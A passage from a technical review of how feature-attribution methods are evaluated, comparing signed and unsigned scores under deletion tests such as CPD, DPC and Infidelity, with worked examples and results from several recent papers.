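Another test by Xie and Al-Moubayed shows that methods can agree perfectly and still fail. For the linear probe, the three methods give identical scores by simple algebra. After Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the global scores ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones 51% of the time, no better than guessing. This rose to 79% when the edit added a clause with a sentiment word.

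### Signed scores that predicted a patch

In another experiment on a language model, signed scores predicted measured effects almost perfectly. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B two versions of a prompt, each followed by the same recorded reasoning. One version presented an answer as a hint, and the other contained the same text but described it as unrelated.

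The researchers recorded how the model's internal activations differed between the two versions at a late layer, and kept the part of this difference that pointed in a new direction compared with two layers earlier. They used this part in two ways:

1. They multiplied it by the gradient of the answer's log probability, which gives a signed prediction of how much adding it would change that probability.
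2. They added it to the activations from the "unrelated" version and measured the actual change. This kind of intervention is known as patching.

The rank correlation between the prediction and the patch's effect was 0.994 over 20 mathematics questions and 0.933 over 62 health questions. The predicted sign was right for 73 of the 82 questions, while always guessing "negative" would have been right for 55. Hu and colleagues had expected the patch to make the answer more likely on average, but some effects were positive and others negative, and the average was close to zero. They chose to count correct signs only after this planned test had failed, so the sign result needs a replication.

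The close match follows largely from calculus, because multiplying a slope by a step gives the change in output, except for the effect of curvature. The researchers added the full difference, so the high correlations show that curvature mattered little even over a step that large.

The test was much harder for Xie and Al-Moubayed's scores than for Hu and colleagues' predictions. Xie and Al-Moubayed's scores explained a probe, but the measured effects were on GPT-2's choice of next word, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could have failed the test. The scores also multiplied each slope by the feature's distance from its average, although the intervention raised the feature by a different amount. Hu and colleagues used the same output, starting point and step for both the prediction and the measurement.

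Their predictions were also less accurate when the change was different. The correlation with the full effect of switching prompts was only 0.33 for mathematics and 0.53 for health, because switching the prompt changes much more than the activations that were patched.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues reworded reading-comprehension questions and recorded how the activations at the prompt's last position changed. They then patched that change into a run on the original question, which shifted the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.90 on average, ignoring signs. Estimates of the patch's effect from a single gradient were off by 0.18 on average. Averaging gradients along the path between the two states, as Integrated Gradients does, reduced this error to 0.13. But the effect of the patch differed from that of the full rewording by 0.39. More accurate gradients can't reduce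 this difference, because the patch leaves out the changes at the prompt's other positions.

### Agreement is not evidence of correctness

Agreement depends on the model as well as on the methods. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks with an extra penalty for disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, training with the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

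Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the network towards a linear function, whose slope is the same everywhere. They also describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along the path, without the final multiplication. If they calculated it that way, they were comparing two directed scores, which would help explain why agreement was already 87% before the extra training. With the multiplication, the two methods can rank features differently even for a linear model. They accept that more agreement alone doesn't make a model easier to interpret, although they think it can serve as a sanity check.

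Agreement between methods that record direction is a limited check on their accuracy, because methods with similar settings tend to make the same mistakes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but notes that methods in high agreement "can still be jointly wrong". It also notes that a single method can give conflicting results when the user changes its baseline or other parameters.

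Recording direction makes local methods agree more closely when they describe the same neighbourhood, and for smooth models their scores converge as that neighbourhood shrinks. Local methods can still disagree with baseline methods, because the slope at the input and the average slope from a distant baseline can have opposite signs and both be correct. Users cannot resolve this disagreement by counting methods, because several methods with the same baseline can share a sign that would lead users to the wrong decision.

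## Deletion tests for signed and unsigned scores

Researchers usually check attribution scores against the model itself with a deletion test, which removes features in order of their scores and tracks the model's output. If the scores are good, removing the top few features should change the output a lot. The way a test sorts the features and measures the change can favour signed scores over unsigned ones, or the reverse.

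### How a deletion test works

For one input, the test runs as follows:

1. Score every feature and sort the features from most to least important.
2. Replace the top feature with an uninformative value, such as zero or the feature's average, and run the model.
3. Replace the next feature as well, run the model again and continue down the list.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed and summarise the curve, for example by the area under it.

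A quick drop in class probability may only mean that the model handles any damaged input badly. Many researchers therefore repeat the test, removing the lowest-ranked features first, and compare the two curves. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used the degradation score for this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. At each step, the score subtracts the class probability in the top-first run from that in the bottom-first run, and it averages these differences. A positive score means that the top features matter more than the bottom ones, while a random order gives a score of about zero.

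With signed scores, "most important" is ambiguous. A feature with a score of −4 may rank near the top by absolute value but near the bottom by signed value. Papers handle this differently. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares a test that ranks features by absolute value with one that ignores every feature whose score is zero or negative. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave signed scores to the words in a language model's prompt, then used the signed ranking for one deletion measure and only the positive scores for another.

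### When good rankings cancel

Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant relative to an average applicant by adding up four contributions. Income adds 5, debts subtract 4, and savings and account age add 1 each, so the total is +3. Replacing a feature's value with the average removes that feature's contribution.

| Ranking | First two features removed | Output | Net change, ignoring sign | Sum of step sizes |
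|---|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute value | Income, debts | 3 → −2 → 2 | 1 | 9 |
| By signed value | Income, savings | 3 → −2 → −3 | 6 | 6 |
| Poor ranking | Savings, account age | 3 → 2 → 1 | 2 | 2 |

The absolute ranking correctly puts the two most influential features first, but their effects cancel, so its net change is the smallest, below even that of the poor ranking.

Tests of attribution methods for time series usually remove all the top-ranked points at once and compare the prediction before and after. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) pointed out in *TIMING* that methods can therefore score well by picking points that all push the prediction the same way, even if each has only a small effect.

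They proposed two replacements that add up the changes along the way, so that opposite changes can't cancel. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the points with the largest absolute scores one by one:

CPD(x) = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

Here F is the list of class probabilities, xₖ is the input after k removals, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Higher is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the points with the smallest absolute scores first. Lower is better for CPP, because removing unimportant points should barely change the prediction.

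The last column of the table is the CPD for a single output with K = 2. The CPP of the absolute ranking is 2, because its two lowest-ranked features are savings and account age. The poor ranking has a CPP of 9. With two classes, the probabilities change by equal and opposite amounts, so the formula counts each change twice.

### The reversal on hospital data

Jang and colleagues tested both kinds of measure on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. A neural network used 32 clinical features at 48 time steps, or 1,536 points per patient, to predict whether each patient would die in hospital. The table includes three recent methods that give unsigned scores.

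| Ranking | Predictions retained after masking 10% of points (lower is better) | CPD, K = 50 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed value | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute value | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The same Integrated Gradients scores did best in the first column when sorted by signed value, but better in the second when sorted by absolute value. Likewise, in the small example, the signed ranking has the larger net change (6 versus 1) and the absolute ranking has the larger sum of steps (9 versus 6).

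Positive and negative effects could cancel almost completely. In another test, Jang and colleagues removed the top 20% of points and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. The average fall was 0.234 when they used Extrmask's ranking and 0.001 when they ranked points by the absolute value of their Integrated Gradients scores.

They call it unfair to compare signed and unsigned rankings by removing many points at once, and they are right if the goal is to find out which method best identifies influential points. But the older test is still a sensible way to find out which points support the prediction. Points that count against the prediction shouldn't rank near the top for that purpose, so the signed ranking's better result on this test is fair.

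*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) still tracks the size of the change in a forecast as deletions accumulate, so positive and negative effects can cancel each other. It compares the result with deletion in random order, which is a useful control, but cancellation can affect both orders.

### Does alternating the signs inflate CPD?

Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating positive and negative points. Whether this works depends on how the features' contributions combine in the output. If they add up, removing a feature changes the output by the same amount whenever it is removed, so two orders that have removed the same features give the same CPD. Alternating can even lower CPD if it puts a weak negative feature ahead of a strong positive one.

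Probabilities behave differently because they can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose four features contribute +4, +3, −2 and −1 to a classifier's log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers add up evidence before converting it to a probability. With no contributions, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5.

| Order of removal | Probability | Sum of changes, one class | Sum of changes in log-odds |
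|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +3, −2, −1 | 0.98 → 0.50 → 0.05 → 0.27 → 0.50 | 1.39 | 10 |
| +4, −2, +3, −1 | 0.98 → 0.50 → 0.88 → 0.27 → 0.50 | 1.71 | 10 |

The warning is therefore correct for probabilities. The second order is a worse ranking by absolute value, but its sum is 23% higher. In the first order, the probability is already at 0.50 when the +3 is removed, so it can't fall much further. In the second, removing the −2 before the +3 raises the probability again, so it can then fall more.

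The same effect works against signed rankings, which remove all the strongest positive features in a row. Some of the gap between 0.248 and 0.342 on MIMIC-III may therefore come from the order of removal rather than from which points each ranking selected. Computing CPD on log-odds would reduce this effect, and eliminate it when the contributions are additive on that scale.

### Results on other datasets

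Jang and colleagues also introduced TIMING, a variant of Integrated Gradients that leaves random stretches of the series unchanged while it moves the rest along the path from the baseline. They calculated CPD on six datasets, replacing 10% of the points with zero.

| Dataset | Best of Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ | Integrated Gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.305 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
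| Physical activity | 0.380 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler faults | 0.496 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer faults | 0.202 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer power use | 0.216 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

Integrated Gradients beat the three recent methods on every dataset, and TIMING always beat Integrated Gradients, although its gain on the freezer data was much smaller than the standard error of 0.11. The replacement value had a large effect. On MIMIC-III, replacing points with their average instead of zero lowered the CPD of Integrated Gradients from 0.549 to 0.243.

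The measures also conflicted on MIMIC-III with a different type of network, a convolutional one. Removing the 20% of points that ContraLSP ranked highest left only 58% of predictions unchanged, by far the best result on that measure. But its CPD of 0.132 was the worst of the eight methods, compared with 0.925 for Integrated Gradients.

These results support ranking points by the absolute value of their Integrated Gradients scores to find influential ones. They don't include a comparison with the signed ranking, which Jang and colleagues report only for MIMIC-III.

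CPD can't test whether the signs are right, because reversing the sign of every score leaves the absolute ranking, and therefore the CPD, unchanged. *TimeSliver* (2026) tests the signs by masking the 2% or 5% of time points with the most negative scores. If the signs are right, the score for the predicted class should rise.

### Signed and unsigned deletion curves

Brocki and Chung compared deletion curves for signed and unsigned scores on images in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023). They removed pixels from the top of each ranking and, in a separate run, from the bottom. With signed scores, removing pixels from the bottom should raise the output, because those pixels are evidence against the predicted class. The lowest-ranked pixels under unsigned scores hardly matter, so the output should stay level when they are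 removed.

Brocki and Chung at first did not find the expected rise in output when they removed pixels with negative scores. The networks had not been trained on images with missing pixels, and their output fell quickly whichever pixels were removed first. Brocki and Chung then trained new networks on images with random pixels and squares set to zero. Removing pixels with negative scores raised the output of these networks. The table gives the area between the bottom-first and top-first curves, where larger is better.

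| Dataset and training | Integrated Gradients, signed | Integrated Gradients, absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Food photographs, ordinary | 11.6 | 22.6 |
| Food photographs, with missing pixels | 67.7 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 14.0 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with missing pixels | 59.6 | 34.9 |

The change in training reversed the ranking of the two scores on both datasets. It lowered accuracy by two percentage points on the food photographs and by 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

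Brocki and Chung conclude that signed scores describe the model more accurately because they contain more information. Signed scores do contain more information, but this test would favour them even if both rankings came from the same perfect scores. For the loan applicant, removing one, two and three features from the top of the signed ranking gives outputs of −2, −3 and −4, while removing them from the bottom gives 7, 6 and 5. The gap is 9 each time. The absolute ranking gives −2, 2 and 1 from the top and 2, 1 and 5 from the bottom, so the gaps are 4, −1 and 4. The average gap is therefore 9 for the signed ranking and 2.3 for the absolute ranking, although all the scores are correct.

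Deleting pixels with negative scores raised the output, which is the stronger finding. It suggests that many of the rapid sign changes between neighbouring pixels, which researchers had often treated as noise, reflected real effects on the output.

### Why a correct gradient can fail

Brocki and Chung used baseline scores for their signed rankings, multiplying each plain gradient by the pixel's value. Without that multiplication, a correct gradient can fail a deletion test, because deleting a feature may raise or lower its value.

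The linear model f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ outputs 5.5 at the input (−1, 0.5, 3, 2). The gradient correctly ranks x₁ first. But x₁ is negative here, so replacing it with zero raises the output to 9.5. A test that requires the output to drop counts this as a failure.

Iselborn and colleagues studied the problem with prediction change (PC), the output after each deletion minus the output just before it. With a good ranking, large drops should come early when deletion starts at the top and late when it starts at the bottom. They trained a linear model and a neural network on credit records, and another pair on photographs of skin lesions. For the linear models, the gradient did only slightly better than random scores on PC, although the gradient of a linear model is exactly its weights.

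They also proved that PC gives the best possible rating to baseline scores that meet two conditions. The scores for any group of features must add up to the output change from removing that group, and the ranking must stay the same as deletion proceeds. Integrated Gradients meets the first condition on linear models.

### Multiplying by two signs

Their solution, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), multiplies each output change by two signs:

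DPC = sign(attribution score) × sign(step) × PC

The step is the feature's new value minus its old one. (The printed formula uses the sign of the new value itself, which would make every DPC zero when the replacement value is zero, as it was in their experiments. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the direction of the step.)

The output should rise if the score and the step have the same sign, and fall if they have opposite signs. DPC is positive if this prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, and its magnitude is the size of the output change.

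The table shows all four cases for f(x) = 2x with steps of 1. The slope is +2, so the score should be positive.

| Score | Step | PC | Does PC count it as a success? | DPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (right) | Down | −2 | Yes | +2 |
| Positive (right) | Up | +2 | No | +2 |
| Negative (wrong) | Down | −2 | Yes | −2 |
| Negative (wrong) | Up | +2 | No | −2 |

The result under PC depends only on whether deletion raised or lowered the feature, while the result under DPC depends on whether the score has the right sign. The paper's account of the four cases is inconsistent. It assumes that the output rises with the feature but then describes the output as rising when the feature falls. It also says that faithful scores give a lower DPC early in the test, but the formula gives a higher one.

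Features should be ranked by absolute score for this test, because a correct negative score also gives a positive DPC. If they were ranked by signed score, both ends of the list would contain large positive DPCs, and we would learn little from comparing them.

DPC has the opposite bias to PC. A correct baseline score for f(x) = 2x is negative when x is below the baseline, so DPC counts it as wrong there. In the experiments, DPC scored the gradient well above other methods on the linear models. On the credit data, it often scored DeepLiftSHAP, a baseline method that approximates SHAP values, below random scores. When Iselborn and colleagues removed the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients, which leaves an average slope, its PC fell and its DPC rose on both neural networks.

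A correct gradient can still fail DPC if the perturbation is large. The bank's curve, f(x) = 4x − x², has a slope of −2 at three accounts, which implies that removing accounts should raise the output. Deleting the feature takes x from 3 to 0, but the output falls from 3 to 0, giving a DPC of −3. Removing only one account raises the output to 4 and gives a DPC of +1. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller, local perturbations in future work, which seems essential for testing a local method on a curved model.

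### Comparison with Infidelity

An older measure, Infidelity, doesn't rank features at all. It perturbs the input at random, uses the scores to predict the output change, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

Infidelity = average of (Σᵢ scoreᵢ × stepᵢ − output change)²

Iselborn and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to keep the test local. With this noise and f(x) = 2x, Infidelity is 0 for a score of 2, 0.16 for a score of 0 and 0.64 for a score of −2. Lower Infidelity is better, so a score with the wrong sign is worse here than a score of 0.

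The researchers compared Infidelity with DPC across 4,744 combinations of model, method and settings. High DPC and low Infidelity are both good, so a negative correlation means the measures agree. They reported LIME separately because it had far more settings than the other methods.

| Model | Rank correlation, other methods | Rank correlation, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
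| Credit records, neural network | −0.42 | +0.70 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

The measures mostly agree, but for LIME on the credit network they strongly disagree, and settings with a better DPC usually had a worse Infidelity. Iselborn and colleagues suspect that outliers and the narrow range of the Infidelity values caused this, and argue that these cases support DPC. That argument goes too far, because a disagreement between two measures doesn't show which is right.

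Another possible reason the two metrics disagree is that DPC uses only the order and signs of the scores, while Infidelity also depends on their size. For f(x) = 2x, a strong ridge penalty that shrinks LIME's score from 2 to 0.02 leaves the DPC unchanged but raises Infidelity from 0 to 0.157. Many of the outliers were similar settings, with scores close to zero. The shrinkage matters to a user who wants to predict the size of a change, but may not matter to one who only wants to know which way the output moves.

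The clearest advantage of DPC over Infidelity is speed. On the lesion photographs, DPC needed 40 model runs per image, compared with 640 for Infidelity. Computing time averaged 594 seconds for DPC and 4,925 for Infidelity, a speedup of 8.3 times, and the median speedup was 9.9 times. DPC also produces the same result every time because it uses no random sampling. This is useful when comparing thousands of settings, although a repeatable measure can still be biased.

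### Why images are harder

DPC worked less well on the photographs than on the credit data. It still favoured local methods more than PC did, but less clearly. Each image had 224 × 224 pixels and the test took only 20 steps, so each step replaced about 2,500 pixels. Iselborn and colleagues added up the scores of those pixels, separately added up the changes to the pixels, and took the sign of each sum. They suspect that conflicting directions within a group partly explain the weaker result.

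For example, suppose two pixels have slopes of +3 and −1, and their steps are −1 and +1.5. The output changes by 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 1.5 = −4.5. The slopes add up to +2 and the steps to +0.5, so DPC predicts a rise and marks an exact gradient as wrong. Multiplying each slope by its own step before adding gives −4.5, which has the correct sign. This version would need no extra model runs and looks like an easy improvement.

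The other likely cause, as it was for Brocki and Chung, is replacing the pixels. A network may respond strangely to an image with thousands of pixels replaced, even if the scores are good.

### Results that depend on the predicted class

Even a test that suits the score can give different results for different classes. Baer and colleagues ran deletion tests on four time-series datasets with two kinds of neural network, five attribution methods and several ways of replacing values. They calculated the degradation score separately for each class.

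They defined a class-adjusted score to expose differences. With two classes, it is the average degradation score minus half the difference between the class averages. If both classes have the same number of examples, the score equals the lower of the two class averages.

On the FordA dataset, occlusion had an average degradation score of 0.205 when the test replaced values with zero, but a class-adjusted score of −0.001. The degradation score was therefore about 0.41 for one class and about zero for the other. From the average alone, the method would look moderately good for both classes.

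Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate some replacement values with a particular class. If a network classifies a run of zeros as class 0, replacing the evidence for class 0 with zeros won't change the prediction, even if the scores correctly identify that evidence. The choice of replacement can also reverse the result for a whole dataset. For occlusion on the wafer data, the degradation score was 0.329 when the test replaced values with a local average and −0.164 with random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement.

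The gradient often did no better than a random order in these tests, and sometimes did worse. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of poor feature identification. But sorting features by signed slope would give a similar result even with exact gradients, as it did for the linear models of Iselborn and colleagues, so the poor result isn't good evidence against the gradient as a directed score.

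In the follow-up *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used artificial data to check whether the class differences were real. Each series was 150 steps of noise with one added pattern, such as a pulse or a wave. The two classes had the same pattern but differed in its height or length. This let the researchers check directly whether high scores fell on the pattern.

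The two checks usually disagreed. The scores located the pattern better for class 1, which had the taller or longer pattern, in seven of eight datasets, but they did better on the deletion test for class 0 in six of the eight. Correlations between the two measures within each dataset and class ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

The deletion test may still have been right about the networks. A network can distinguish a long pattern from a short one using only a few points near the end of the pattern, and scores that describe such a network accurately would miss most of the pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But a deletion test can't replace a check of whether scores locate the pattern that separates the classes. Anyone who reports a deletion test should give the results for each class and try more than one replacement value.

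### Matching the test to the score

A test should ask the model the same question that the score answers. For the main kinds of score, this suggests the following choices.

| Kind of score | Suitable test | Result that supports the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | CPD from the top and CPP from the bottom | Large changes at the top, small ones at the bottom |
| Signed baseline score, such as occlusion or Integrated Gradients | Delete positive and negative features separately, using the score's own baseline | The output falls without the positive features and rises without the negative ones |
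| Directed, such as the gradient or LIME on continuous features | DPC with small steps, or Infidelity with small noise if size matters | The output moves as the score and step predict |
| Mean output change, such as local feature permutation | Perturb one feature many times and average the new output changes | The new average matches the score |

Researchers can compare a signed method with an unsigned one by taking the absolute values of the signed scores and then using CPD for both. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) takes the absolute value before ranking. Such a comparison tests only how well each method finds influential features, so the signs need a separate test.

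None of the ranking tests suits the score in the last row of the table, because deletion changes a feature only once. For the function f(x) = 2x, the mean output change is correctly zero, but deleting the feature can change the output by any amount. A deletion test would wrongly penalize the score for that change.
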